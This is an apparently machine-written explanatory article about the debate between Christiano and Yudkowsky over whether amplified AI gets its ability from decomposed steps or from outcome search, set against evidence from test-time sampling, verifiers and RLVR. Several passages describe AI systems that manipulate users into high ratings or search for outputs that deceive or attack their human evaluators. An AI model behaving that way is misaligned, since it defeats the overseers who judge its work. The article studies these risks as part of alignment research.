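# Test-time search and reinforcement-trained reasoning as evidence on where AI capability comes from

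## What is the dispute over where an amplified system's ability comes from?

Iterated amplification is a proposal for building AI systems that are much more capable than people but still do what people want. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who was at OpenAI for part of this time, developed it in the second half of the 2010s. It starts with a weak model that people trust. A person and many copies of the model work on a problem together, developers train a new model to give the group's answer directly, and the process repeats with the new model. If it works, ability grows with each round, and nobody has to instruct a powerful system to reach a result by whatever means it can find.

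Critics doubt that anyone can get great ability on those terms. The best known is Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the aims their users intend. Yudkowsky thinks a system that solves very hard problems does so because something in it, or in the process that produced it, searches for whatever leads to the desired result. This is outcome search, which means choosing among candidate actions, answers or models by their predicted or measured results. Critics of amplification call it consequentialist search. They worry that a strong search for a high score will also find ways to get it that nobody wanted, such as deceiving the person who gives the score.

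The other possible source of ability is step composition, in which a model chains together steps it has already learned. Each step follows because it fits the context, without any check on its final result. *Factored Cognition*, a guide from the nonprofit research lab Ought, draws a similar distinction between process-based systems, which rely on task decompositions that people can understand, and outcome-based systems, which rely on end-to-end optimization with supervision of final results. Iterated amplification is process-based, and the dispute is about how capable such systems can become before someone has to reintroduce outcome search.

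### Terms from language modelling

A base model is a language model trained only to predict text, before any training on rewards. Given the start of a text, it assigns a probability to every possible next word or word fragment. Sampling means drawing from those probabilities, one word or fragment at a time, until the answer is complete, so the same question can produce a different answer each time.

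Chain of thought is the reasoning that a model writes out before its answer. To evaluate ((9 × 2 + 7) × 1 − 1), a model can give a number straight away, or it can write out the steps, replacing 9 × 2 with 18, then 18 + 7 with 25, and so on until it reaches 24. *Factored Cognition*, a post from the open research group EleutherAI, reports a major improvement on sums of this kind when a language model works in steps. The post's explanation is that a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, can do only a fixed amount of computation in one step, so writing more steps gives it more computation.

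A verifier is a program or model that judges whether an answer, or a step towards one, is correct. A simple example is a set of tests for a piece of code. Outcome training is reinforcement learning that rewards a model when its final answer passes an automatic check. Papers call it reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). A reasoning model is a language model that writes long chains of thought as a result of outcome training.

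### How iterated amplification works

Developers who train a model need some way to tell how well it is doing. In Go, the rules determine who has won, and in photograph labelling, people can judge the labels. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) discusses tasks where neither method is available, such as designing a transit system or making economic policy. One person cannot tell whether the work is good, and waiting years for the results is too slow. Developers then tend to use a proxy, such as user-reported satisfaction. This may track long-term benefit fairly well, but a system that learns to maximize it may end up manipulating users into giving high ratings.

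Their method builds the missing judgement from smaller ones. A human expert H receives a question Q, asks a model X a series of subquestions, and uses X's answers to write an answer A to Q. The paper's notation for this combination of H and several copies of X is Amplify^H(X). X then learns, through ordinary supervised learning, to predict the combination's answer. This second stage is distillation, which trains a model to reproduce directly what a slower or larger process produced.

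A small example helps. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model Generated Reasoning* (2023) describes a way of splitting questions in which a language model answers each subquestion in a separate context, so that it sees nothing of the original question. One illustration in the paper concerns whether Scooby Doo would fit in a kangaroo's pouch:

- What type of animal is Scooby Doo? A brown Great Dane.
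- How big is an average Great Dane? A male stands 32 to 36 inches at the shoulder and weighs 120 to 200 pounds.
- How big is an average kangaroo pouch? About 12 inches deep and 8 inches wide, with an opening of about 5 inches.

Together, the three subanswers give a clear no, although none of them mentions both the dog and the pouch. In iterated amplification, H would choose the subquestions and combine the answers. Distillation would then train X to answer no immediately, and in the next round H could use the improved X to help with larger questions that include this one as a small part.

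At the start of training, X answers at random, so H is in effect working alone. X first learns to answer the questions that H can answer unaided. H can then use X's answers to subquestions to manage slightly harder questions, which X learns in turn, so X's training target keeps improving as X does. To save the expert's time, another model learns to imitate how H splits questions and combines answers, and this model produces most of the training data.

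The distilled model does not contain the tree of subquestions. Christiano and colleagues expected that it might solve a task in a totally different way from the human decomposition, such as by using heuristics that treat the problem as a whole. They thought this flexibility was important because solving the pieces of a problem independently can be very inefficient. It also means that no one can infer how the distilled model works internally from the decomposition alone, even if the decomposition is trustworthy.

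### HCH, the idealised limit

Christiano also described what the process would approach if it ran without limit. His *Humans Consulting HCH* (paulfchristiano, 2018) presents a hypothetical person, Hugh, with a question-answering machine. The machine answers exactly as Hugh would if he had access to the machine. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on. This arrangement is called HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH".

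The recursion helps only if each Hugh passes on a smaller problem than he received. A commenter on the post gave the example of a mathematical conjecture. The first Hugh cannot prove it but sees that it would follow from three lemmas, and hands each lemma to a copy. The copy working on lemma A reduces it to three simpler lemmas and hands those on. Eventually some copies receive statements they can prove directly, and they pass their proofs back up.

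Another commenter proposed a limited version of such a tree with ten levels, in which each person has one day to think and can send ten queries to the level below. That adds up to about 1.1 billion days of thought, or some three million years. Christiano guessed that this was roughly enough to get from no calculus to general relativity, at least with some strengthening of the model, and added that most people are less optimistic. The commenter was not persuaded, arguing that a day is too short even to become fluent in calculus. Much of the later argument depends on this example, because the tree has plenty of total thinking time but no person in it has more than a day.

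### Parts, wholes and an algorithm that nobody understands

Yudkowsky's *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018) raises several objections, with Christiano's replies between them. The first is that a system made of aligned parts may not be aligned as a whole. Yudkowsky borrows a thought experiment from the philosopher John Searle, in which an English speaker shuffles pieces of paper by rule so that the room as a whole holds a conversation in Chinese. The person understands no Chinese and so can't use the conversation to order the dish they prefer. Similarly, a crowd of decent people could each operate one element of a computer without any of them knowing what the program does, and their decency would have no effect on it. Yudkowsky argues that an agent's good intentions affect only what the agent understands.

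Christiano did not claim otherwise, but replied that misalignment has causes, namely "specific optimization pressures in the system that create trouble". His plan was to start with weak agents that do no problematic optimization internally, combine them in a way that adds ability but no such optimization, and repeat. One reader objected that such pressure is always present, as it is between any employer and employee. Christiano answered that removing it was his goal and that he was not claiming to have achieved it. He listed several ways it could return, including the selection of ideas that spread well through the tree and the imitated human's occasional scheming thoughts.

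Yudkowsky then asked by what mechanism such a system could invent Hessian-free optimization, a technique for training neural networks that uses the curvature of the error function without writing out the full matrix of second derivatives. In his example, each agent runs for one day, starts out knowing concrete arithmetic, and is bright enough to understand algebra by evening. He chose this technique because no everyday metaphor conveys it well enough for someone without calculus to use it in a design. He could see only one way for the system to succeed, which was for the agents to carry out, step by step, a powerful algorithm that none of them understood. Both the ability and the optimization target would then belong to the algorithm rather than the agents. The algorithm might, for example, search for outputs that win the agents' approval, and a strong enough search of that kind would find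 ways to fool them.

The two were closer on this point than the tone suggests. Christiano agreed that aligned agents can implement unaligned optimization, and that amplification fails if they do. He thought the disagreement was about "the decomposability of cognitive work", meaning whether hard thinking splits into pieces that people can do with understanding. He wanted to settle it by finding simple, concrete tasks on which their intuitions differed and running the test.

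In the comments on the exchange, one participant thought it plausible that large teams of scientists with a week each could safely reproduce any human intellectual progress, but doubted that ten million scientists with ten minutes each could match one scientist with a week, unless they turned into "human transistors". Another commenter, evidently Christiano, replied that people can distribute anything they can formalize. He conceded that replacing flashes of creative insight carried a risk. A tree of people could do it by generating and evaluating a great many candidate solutions, but this would introduce a powerful optimization, which might find a candidate that attacks the evaluators. He hoped that judging candidates securely would be easier to decompose than inventing them. Even the amplification side therefore considered some outcome search possible in 2018, and the argument was partly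 about whether anyone could keep it under control.

### The argument over AlphaGo

AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that DeepMind presented in 2017, was Christiano's model for the scheme. According to *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (Christiano, 2017), the program learns two functions of the board position, p, which predicts the move the program will eventually choose, and v, which predicts who will win. To pick a move, the program uses p and v to guide 1,600 steps of Monte Carlo tree search, a procedure that explores possible moves and replies and concentrates on the promising ones. Training then pushes p towards the move that the search selected. As p improves, so does the search, which then gives p a better target.

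| | AlphaGo Zero | Iterated amplification |
|---|---|---|
| What the fast model learns to predict | The move that the search will choose | The answer that a person with many helpers will give |
| The slow process that improves on it | Tree search guided by p and v | Splitting the question, answering the parts, combining the answers |
| Check from outside the loop | The rules of Go, which settle who won | None |

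Yudkowsky's objection concerned the bottom row. He argued that AlphaGo's loop stays on target because a crisp formal criterion sits at the end of the search. His contrasting example was a neural network that plays somewhat better Go the longer it runs. Someone trains a second network to jump straight to the state the first one reaches after 100 rounds, runs it for another 200, and repeats the process. Nothing guarantees that play keeps improving. The network may settle on a wrong opinion, and without an outside measure the procedure cannot detect the error. Yudkowsky concluded that amplification without an external check works only to the extent that the thing being amplified already has the capacity to become very smart in the limit.

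Christiano accepted most of this. He wrote that amplification cannot do better than letting a person think for an arbitrarily long time, but that people who think long enough will converge on good enough answers to the questions that matter. In a reply under the 2017 post, again evidently his, he conceded that AlphaGo Zero is "better-grounded" than amplification and more likely to be stable. Even a simulated game between bad players has a winner, but a tree of people answering questions has no equivalent signal. The definition of HCH has the same weakness. When a commenter pointed out that it may allow several solutions, including one in which a single persuasive answer spreads through every copy, Christiano agreed that someone would have to do work to rule out the bad ones.

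Christiano nevertheless had a reason for not wanting a check like AlphaGo's. *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* argues that using tree search to achieve a simple goal in the real world would not preserve alignment, because the goal would leave out most of what people care about. Letting a well-meaning agent think for longer might preserve it. Yudkowsky thinks the loop works because of the external criterion, which Christiano thinks would make such a loop dangerous outside a board game.

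The 2018 paper partly tested whether a loop can stay stable without the criterion. Christiano and colleagues used five algorithmic tasks. In one, the model sees a permutation of 64 items and must find where an item ends up after up to 64 applications. Applying a permutation 64 times is the same as applying it 32 times and then 32 times more, so problems like this split neatly. Amplification learned all five tasks almost as fast as supervised learning from the correct answers, using about twice the computation per question. It needed tens of thousands of examples of how to split a question, whereas supervised learning needed tens of millions of solved examples. This is decent evidence that the loop need not drift when the splitting is right. It is weak evidence about the Hessian-free case, because a hand-coded algorithm did the splitting in place of a person, and its programmers already knew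 how to solve the tasks. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that the experiments do not show whether people can decompose interesting real-world problems.

### Imitation and what it leaves out

Yudkowsky did find one thing attractive about the proposal. A perfect imitation of a decent person would have that person's properties and no others. That is not true of a system that has learned to maximize a reward, because training on results enforces only the property that someone can test. He illustrated the difference with a program that solves Rubik's Cubes. It is easy to check that the program solves the cube, but much harder to check that nobody also optimized it for something else, such as modulating the computer's memory to send out phone signals.

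Imitating an expert perfectly, however, is harder than outperforming one. Building a program that beats a great Go player is easier than building one whose games a scholar could not tell from that player's own. Yudkowsky expected that any imitation good enough to be safe would need a system that was already dangerously capable, and that one that was easier to build would lose the safety guarantee. Christiano did not plan to rely on exact copies, and hoped that a smarter overseer, itself a product of amplification, could inspect the model in training and catch undesirable side effects. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, summarised the exchange in a newsletter. He worried most about the limits of decomposition and the difficulty of imitation, but expected that experiments could resolve the first concern.

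The experiments came slowly. In the comments on *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, a commenter (apparently Christiano, from the context) predicted good demonstrations of people breaking down such tasks within one to two years. When a reader asked two years later whether these had appeared, the reply was that they had not, and that progress was reasonable but much slower than he had hoped.

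### The general claim about problem-solving

In September 2021 Yudkowsky and Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, returned to the subject in a series of online conversations. Ngo was less sure that alignment would be so hard, and asked Yudkowsky what he meant by consequentialism. Yudkowsky answered that many problems consist of finding an input x that the world turns into a result R(x) that gets a high score from a function S. Anything that reliably finds such inputs is doing consequentialist work, whatever its inner design. "What's consequentialist isn't the system that does the work", Yudkowsky said, "it's the work you're trying to do!" In his view, even a mindless time machine that emitted whatever outputs led to more paperclips would qualify, and would be just as dangerous.

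This goes further than the 2018 objection, which concerned one particular scheme, and it makes the claim harder to test. A cat that pounces on a mouse may be running no search at that moment. In an exchange about cats, Yudkowsky still counted such reflexes as part of a consequentialist loop, because past failures and successes had adjusted the cat's brain. By the same reasoning, researchers could find no search inside a running AI model and still not have refuted him, if earlier training had selected the model on results. He did say he would be surprised to learn that problems he had taken for searches of this form were not search problems after all.

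Ngo had several doubts. He suggested that a central feature of search is considering many possibilities, yet a poet may look only a few words ahead, weigh a couple of options and still produce a highly optimized poem. He also cited GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, as some evidence against a tight link between reasoning and goal pursuit, because it could do a range of reasoning tasks without being very agentic. Yudkowsky attributed GPT-3's performance to a vast number of memorized shallow patterns and did not expect that approach alone to reach general intelligence. But he allowed that a shallow mind might prove a theorem somewhat beyond human reach through sheer breadth of memory and depth of search. He thought an AI mathematician built like GPT-3 would still need an outer framework like AlphaZero's to direct it.

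In the next conversation, Ngo and Yudkowsky argued about what kind of evidence could support such a broad theory. Ngo noted that powerful abstractions tend to apply less cleanly to real systems, and asked for successful predictions made in advance. Yudkowsky replied that the theory's predictions are mostly things everyone already knows, such as that people want some things more than others and act on what they expect to happen. He thought one had to reason from natural selection and human beings because they were the only examples of general problem-solvers. Ngo's request seems fair, because a theory that fits those two cases very well may still predict little about a model trained on text, which came about in a different way.

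### Why language models are a new test

Nobody in 2018 could run the experiment Christiano had in mind on a serious problem. The model in his own study began with random answers, and a program had to take the human's role. A base model starts with many reasoning steps learned from human writing. It was trained to predict the next word, not to solve the problem, although many of the people who wrote its training text had done some searching themselves. A base model is therefore a reasonable stand-in for the limited but competent helper that both sides had argued about in the abstract.

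In 2021 Yudkowsky remarked that one could not run GPT-3 at a greater search depth, as one could with DeepMind's game-playing system MuZero. This was part of his reason for thinking that general AI would not look much like GPT-3, since he expected the dangerous systems to have a dial that someone could turn up. Language models now have roughly this kind of dial. They often do better when they write a longer chain of thought, or when someone samples many answers and uses a verifier to pick one. A longer chain need not involve any check on results, whereas picking with a verifier is a plain form of outcome search. Outcome training complicates this distinction because it selects on results beforehand, but the resulting model may then simply write out its steps, much like Yudkowsky's cat. Researchers can still add or omit each of the three separately on the same base model and measure the difference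 in ability.

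## How could search over outcomes be told apart from chained learned steps?

Yudkowsky's claim covers selection on results anywhere in a system's history, so researchers can test it only if they specify where the selection happens, remove it, and see how much ability the system loses.

### Four places where selection can happen

Selection on outcomes can happen during training, most obviously in outcome training, but the name of a training method is a poor guide to whether it happened. A developer can draw a thousand answers, discard those that fail a check, and train a model to imitate the rest. This is ordinary supervised learning, but on data selected by a verifier. For this reason, Li and Liu (2026) argue in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* that comparisons between imitation and reinforcement learning mean little unless researchers specify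 where the examples came from.

Selection can also happen in a program outside the model. The program draws several answers or possible next steps from the model and keeps whichever a verifier scores highest. Best-of-n is the simplest such program, and tree search is more elaborate. The program doesn't change the model's weights, so researchers can remove this selection by switching the program off.

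Search over outcomes may also happen in the written chain of thought. A model looking for two whole numbers that add up to 10 and multiply to 21 might write that 4 and 6 give 24, which is too big, and then that 3 and 7 give 21. This is search over outcomes even though no outside program runs it and only the model's own arithmetic checks the results. Readers can spot it when the text reflects how the model reached its answer, but Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) warn in *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* that long traces can also rationalize an answer or hide its actual cause.

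Finally, a network might search within its activations, the numbers it computes to produce each next word. It could represent several continuations, estimate where each one leads, and write only the one it rates highest. The text would look like chained learned steps, so researchers would have to study the activations to find the search.

Selection on outcomes during training does not imply that the model searches over outcomes when it runs. Li and colleagues sort training data by whether feedback applies to the final answer, an intermediate step, a single action in an environment, or a whole episode of actions. They add that these categories describe only the supervision, not whether the trained model uses such feedback when it runs. Outcome training could produce a model that does not search, or one that has learned to search in its chain of thought. Christiano wanted to keep strong selection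 on results out of the whole process, including training, so finding no search in the running model would answer only part of the question.

### What each account predicts

| Experiment | If outcome search supplies the ability | If step composition supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the verifier | Ability falls back towards the base model's level | Ability mostly stays, provided the model can write out its steps |
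| Train a fresh model to imitate the strong system's reasoning, with no reward | The copy manages familiar problems but falls behind on new ones | The copy does about as well as the original |
| Draw many answers from the base model | Correct answers to hard problems do not appear in any practical number of draws | Correct answers appear, but rarely |
| Set problems that combine familiar skills in a new way | The model fails until something selects on the result of the whole combination | The model succeeds once each skill is reliable |

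Researchers can quickly remove the verifier from a sampling program, but they can't remove its effect from a model that has already been trained with it. To test its role in training, they have to train a second model on the same problems without the verifier and compare the two.

Imitation is harder to interpret. If the strong system was trained on outcomes, its written reasoning already reflects that selection. A model that imitated it well would then show that no verifier is needed at run time, which Yudkowsky could accept as easily as he accepted the cat's reflexes. Li and Liu propose a fairer comparison than the usual one, between a reward-trained model and a model that imitates samples already selected by a verifier or a search. If both do equally well, their performance came from the selected examples, and the choice of training method mattered little. A third model that imitated unselected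 reasoning would show how much the selection helped.

Sampling many answers from the base model has the opposite problem, because using a verifier to pick the good one is itself a search over outcomes. A success shows both that the model already had the steps and that getting a reliable answer required selecting on results. Both sides can cite this result as support unless they agree beforehand on how many samples count as a lot.

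The experiment on new combinations is the most relevant to the 2018 disagreement about decomposability. If models can combine skills they learned separately, that is direct evidence for Christiano's side, although the tasks in such experiments are far simpler than inventing an optimization method.

### Search that finds and imitation that stores

Search and learned steps could also work together. Search would find solutions that the model rarely reaches by itself, and the model would learn by imitation to produce them without searching. Yudkowsky described AlphaGo in roughly this way in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*. He noted that a short search guided by what was learned is weaker than a longer search but stronger than the short search alone.

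Christiano and colleagues likewise called iterated amplification closely related to Expert Iteration, a training scheme with the same kind of loop. So neither side treated search and imitation as strict alternatives. They disagreed about whether having people break questions into parts could replace searching for a high score.

If the mixed account is right, removing the verifier from the running system should reduce performance only slightly, because the model has stored what the search found. Removing it from training should stop further progress. A copy trained by imitation should reach the original's level and then stop improving. The account is hard to refute because a good result for either side can be made to fit it. Its predictions are definite only when they include numbers, and the most useful number is how many candidates the search must go through for each thing the model stores.

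### Pass@k and its limits

Researchers usually measure this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model with a 2% chance per attempt will usually fail on a single try, but the chance that 256 attempts all fail is 0.98^256, or about 0.6%, so its pass@256 is about 99.4%.

In practice nobody knows p. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, drew n answers to each problem, with n at least as large as k, and counted the number c that were correct. They then averaged this estimate over the problems:

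pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n, so the fraction is the share of possible batches of k answers that contain no correct one. With ten answers, one of them correct, and k = 5, the fraction is 126/252 and the estimate is 50%. The formula with C(n, k) is unbiased, meaning that its errors average out to zero. Substituting c/n for p would give 1 − 0.9^5, or 41%, in the same example, and such estimates are too low on average.

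Pass@k is best-of-k with a perfect verifier, as Chen and colleagues point out. One version of Codex, their code-writing model, produced at least one correct program in 100 samples for 77.5% of the test problems. Picking the sample with the highest average log-probability under the model solved only 44.5%. Pass@k therefore measures what a model can produce, and a user without a good verifier may get much less. Pass@k also depends on the sampling temperature, which controls how random the samples are. For one model, the best temperature was 0.2 for a single attempt and 0.8 for a hundred.

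Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used pass@k to test what training adds. This measure counts a problem as within a model's reach if any of k samples solves it. They found that base models overtake their outcome-trained versions at large k. Because wrong reasoning in mathematics can reach the right number by luck, they read the models' reasoning on the hardest questions the models had solved. On a set of school mathematics problems, the base model had at least one valid chain of thought for 24 of 25 such questions, so luck does not seem to explain much of its success.

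The choice of k is a deeper difficulty. Yue and colleagues concede that with an astronomically large k, even random words would eventually produce a correct solution. A language model gives some probability to almost every sequence of words, so asking whether it could ever produce an answer rules out almost nothing. Li and Liu suggest asking instead what a model can produce within a finite budget, which they call its accessible support. Ordinary sampling regularly produces behaviours in "basins". Behaviours in "tails" turn up only after many draws, and those behind "barriers" require the model to get through a series of unlikely intermediate steps. These categories depend on the base model, the sampling method and the budget, so they do not give a fixed line between old and new ability.

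Averages can also hide gains on individual problems. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracks individual problems through outcome training. Some that the model had failed in 256 attempts became solvable, but others dropped out of reach, and the total number solvable fell. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) addresses this by first grouping problems by how the base model does on them, from easily solved to out of reach. Studies are also hard to compare because, as Li and colleagues observe, those that report an expansion often change different conditions. They may train for longer, add solutions from outside the model, change the measure of success, or allow more rounds of interaction.

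### How far best-of-n can move a model

Best-of-n can move a model's output distribution only a limited distance from the original, as measured by the KL divergence. This is the average logarithm of how much more probable each output has become, taken over the outputs that selection now produces. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that the divergence is at most log n − (n − 1)/n nats, the unit for natural logarithms. Many papers had given that formula as the exact value.

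At n = 1000 the bound is 6.91 − 1.00, about 5.9 nats, or 8.5 bits. Doubling n raises it by just under one bit. The true figure can be much smaller. In an example from Beirami and colleagues, a model has two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. Selection can at most raise the probability of the better output from one half to one, which is one bit however large n becomes. The bound is nearly exact when each output is so improbable that the n draws almost never contain a repeat.

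Best-of-n sampling can return an answer only if it appears among the n draws, so it can make any given answer at most n times more likely than it is in a single draw. If a model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, best-of-1000 with a perfect verifier would solve it 63% of the time. If the model's chance per attempt is one in a billion, best-of-1000 would raise it only to about one in a million.

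Outcome training can move a model further. Developers often add a penalty for drifting from the base model, and Li and Liu show that the ideal result then gives each answer y a probability proportional to p₀(y) × e^(R(y)/β), where p₀ is the base model's probability, R is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, training multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e^(1/β), which is very large when β is small. In practice, though, training can reward only answers that the model produces, so it is not obvious how it could help with a problem the model always fails.

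### A problem with 20 steps

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who argues that language models owe most of their ability to imitation, gives a useful example. Suppose a problem has 20 steps that must all go right, and the base model gets each one right 10% of the time. If the steps are independent, it solves the whole problem once in 10^20 attempts, so no one will ever see it succeed. If outcome training then raises the chance per step to 95%, the model solves the problem with probability 0.95^20, or about 36%.

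Training raises pass@k from practically zero to nearly 1 when k is about ten. Yet each right step has become only 9.5 times more probable, or about 3.2 bits. Over 20 steps this adds up to 65 bits, far more than best-of-1000 could supply by choosing among finished answers. Byrnes would not call this a genuinely new solution pathway, because the base model already took each step some of the time. Pass@k cannot show whether he is right, because its value would be the same if the model had learned a method it previously lacked.

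Training can teach a model to solve a long problem even if the model never finds the full solution by chance, because the same steps occur in shorter problems. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, tested this with four symbolic systems, one of which adds numbers written in a letter code. They used outcome training on single-operation problems, then tested the models on problems with two to five operations. Their arithmetic is the same as Byrnes's on a smaller scale. If each step succeeds 30% of the time, all five succeed about 0.24% of the time, and at 70% per step this rises to about 17%. Of the test problems that the base models had failed in all 128 attempts, the trained models solved 22.6% at least one time in eight.

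Wang and colleagues count this as a new capability, while Byrnes uses the same explanation of how it arose to deny that it is new, so they disagree largely over the word "new". Wang and colleagues also set a fairly loose threshold for inability, since a model that fails 128 times could still have a true success rate of up to about 2.3%. A model with the 0.24% rate in their own example would succeed at least once in 128 attempts about a quarter of the time. The model could probably already solve some of the problems, but so rarely that the sample missed it.

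In these experiments, each training problem had only one step, the final answer, so checking the outcome also checked the step. On a longer problem the two checks differ, and the amount of search needed depends on how often a check is possible. Suppose the model in Byrnes's example stays at 10% per step, but a perfect verifier can inspect its progress at regular intervals and send it back to the last good point.

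| Steps between checks | Expected attempts to solve the 20-step problem |
|---|---|
| 1 | 200 |
| 2 | 1,000 |
| 5 | 400,000 |
| 10 | 20 billion |
| 20 (final answer only) | 10^20 |

If the verifier can check every step, each step takes ten draws on average, so about 200 draws are enough for the whole problem. *Rethinking Optimal Verification Granularity for Compute-Efficient Test-Time Scaling* (2025) makes the same point with a monkey that types at random until Shakespeare appears. The expected number of attempts at each stretch between checks grows exponentially with the number of characters in it. The effect is milder in ordinary text generation, where Beirami and colleagues report that choosing the best candidate block by block generally achieves a similar trade-off between reward and drift with a tenth as many samples.

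The figure of 200 depends heavily on the verifier being perfect. Suppose it accepts every right step but also lets through 1% of the wrong ones. Wrong steps are nine times as common as right ones, so about 8% of the accepted steps are wrong, and the finished solution is correct only 18% of the time. If 5% of wrong steps get through, the solution is correct about once in 1,700 runs. Verifiers trained to judge steps make such errors. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) analyses how the errors build up and shows that a model can limit the damage by sometimes erasing part of what it has written and trying again. Real reasoning can also be more forgiving than this example, because a problem often has several routes to the answer and a model may correct a mistake later.

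Checking steps is still selection, but a much weaker kind than Yudkowsky had in mind. The verifier chooses among about ten candidates at a time and checks whether each is a valid step, so even a strong search has little room to find an invalid step that passes, at least if whoever checks the step understands it. When only the final answer can be checked, the steps must already be reliable or the search must be enormous. The amount of outcome search needed to invent something like Hessian-free optimization therefore depends on whether someone can recognise a good intermediate step before the whole method works.

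## How much does sampling many answers and picking one add?

How much a model gains from repeated sampling depends on how the program picks one of the answers. A vote uses only the model's own answers, while a checker adds information about which ones are right. Running both on the same samples shows how much that information helps.

### How the picking works

In majority voting, also called self-consistency, a program samples n answers to a question, extracts the final result from each and returns the most common one. It doesn't check whether any result is right. Suppose a model gives the right result 30% of the time and scatters the rest of its answers over many different wrong ones. A single sample is right 30% of the time, but a vote over many samples is almost always right. If the model instead gives the right result 10% of the time and one particular wrong result 20% of the time, a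 vote over many samples is almost always wrong, so a single sample does better. Voting needs short results that a program can compare, which rules out essays and most written proofs.

With an exact checker, the success rate of best-of-n equals pass@n. The clearest example is Lean, a formal language for mathematics in which a program checks every step of a proof.

Most questions have no exact checker, so developers train a scorer. They collect many answers, label each one right or wrong, and train a model to predict the label. The program then returns the answer with the highest predicted score. Weighted voting combines scoring with voting by adding up the scores of all answers that reach the same result and returning the result with the largest total. In both methods, the scorer's information about what is correct comes from the labels on earlier questions, because the correct result for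 the new question is not available to it.

### Samples in place of a larger model

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) drew up to 10,000 samples per problem and measured average pass@k, which they call coverage. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs with test suites, an open model from DeepSeek fixed 15.9% in one attempt and 56% within 250 attempts. The best system at the time fixed 43% in a single attempt. On programming contest problems, the coverage of Gemma-2B, a small Google model, rose from 0.02% with one sample to 7.1% with 10,000.

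Coverage often followed a simple curve, c ≈ exp(a·k^b), where k is the number of samples and a and b are constants fitted to each model and task. If b is −0.5, for example, quadrupling the samples halves the logarithm of coverage. Coverage of 25% would rise to 50%, and then to 71% if the samples were quadrupled again. But none of the eight Pythia models solved a single contest problem in 10,000 attempts, and Brown and colleagues suspect that these models had seen too little code in training.

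If each sample takes little computation, a small model with many attempts may do better than a large model with one for the same total computation. Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, using a version of Google's PaLM 2 on competition mathematics. They sorted questions into five levels of difficulty by how often the model solved them in 2,048 attempts, and chose the best way to use computation at each level. At some compute budgets, this matched best-of-n with a quarter of the computation. They also compared the model with one about 14 times larger, using equal total computation for training and use. The smaller model with extra attempts often won on easy and intermediate questions, especially if it would answer few questions over its lifetime. On the hardest questions, extra attempts helped very little, and the larger model was a better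 use of computation.

Later work found that sampling can make up for even larger differences in model size. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) reports that a model with one billion parameters can outperform one with 405 billion on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, if it uses a well-chosen sampling strategy. The best strategy depended on the model, the scorer and the difficulty of the problem. Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models*, generated over 30 billion tokens (words or word fragments) with eight open models and likewise found no strategy that was best in every case.

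Repeated sampling also changes how developers should train a model. In *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026), Roberts, Cho and colleagues use the standard approximations that training takes 6ND arithmetic operations, for N parameters and D tokens of training text, and that producing k samples takes 2Nk operations per token. By this estimate, 140 billion operations per token are enough for one sample from a model with 70 billion parameters, or 70 samples from a model with one billion. They fitted scaling laws to 106 small models and found that the best plan is to train a much smaller model on far more text than the usual 20 tokens per parameter. This was still true after a later round of supervised training. All their models had fewer than a billion parameters and the tasks were easy, so the forecasts for large models are extrapolations. They also measured success by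 pass@k, which assumes a perfect verifier.

### The ceiling set by an imperfect verifier

That assumption matters a great deal. Suppose 1% of a model's answers are right, and a verifier accepts every right answer but also 5% of the wrong ones. Out of 10,000 answers, it accepts 100 right ones and 495 wrong ones, so an accepted answer is right only about 17% of the time. Drawing more answers makes it more likely that the verifier accepts one, but an accepted answer is still right only 17% of the time. To raise that to 90%, the verifier would have to accept only about one in 900 of the wrong answers. If the model were stronger and 30% of its answers were right, an accepted answer would be right about 90% of the time even with the 5% error rate.

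Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured the ceiling on resampling with HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks. They let models resample until a program passed the original tests, then ran a much larger hidden test suite on the programs that had passed. Weaker models produced more wrong programs that passed the original tests. For several of these models, even unlimited resampling would not match one attempt by GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main model. Much of the effect came from tasks with poor tests.

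In a second experiment, Stroebl and colleagues gave one point for a right program and subtracted a penalty for a wrong one. Even with free computation, the best number of attempts was often below ten. Problems that take many attempts tend to be hard, and a program that finally passes on a hard problem is more likely to be a false positive. In the 17% example, if the penalty is also one point, each accepted answer loses 0.66 points on average, so the best number of attempts is zero.

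When results are short, a vote among the accepted ones can partly get around the ceiling. If the wrong results that pass the verifier all differ from each other, the right one can still be the most common, and the vote will select it. This fails if the verifier keeps accepting the same mistake.

Roberts and colleagues' calculation favours weaker models with more attempts, but Stroebl and colleagues found these models' accepted answers the least reliable. Small models trained for repeated sampling are therefore a safer choice for formal proofs than for code with limited tests.

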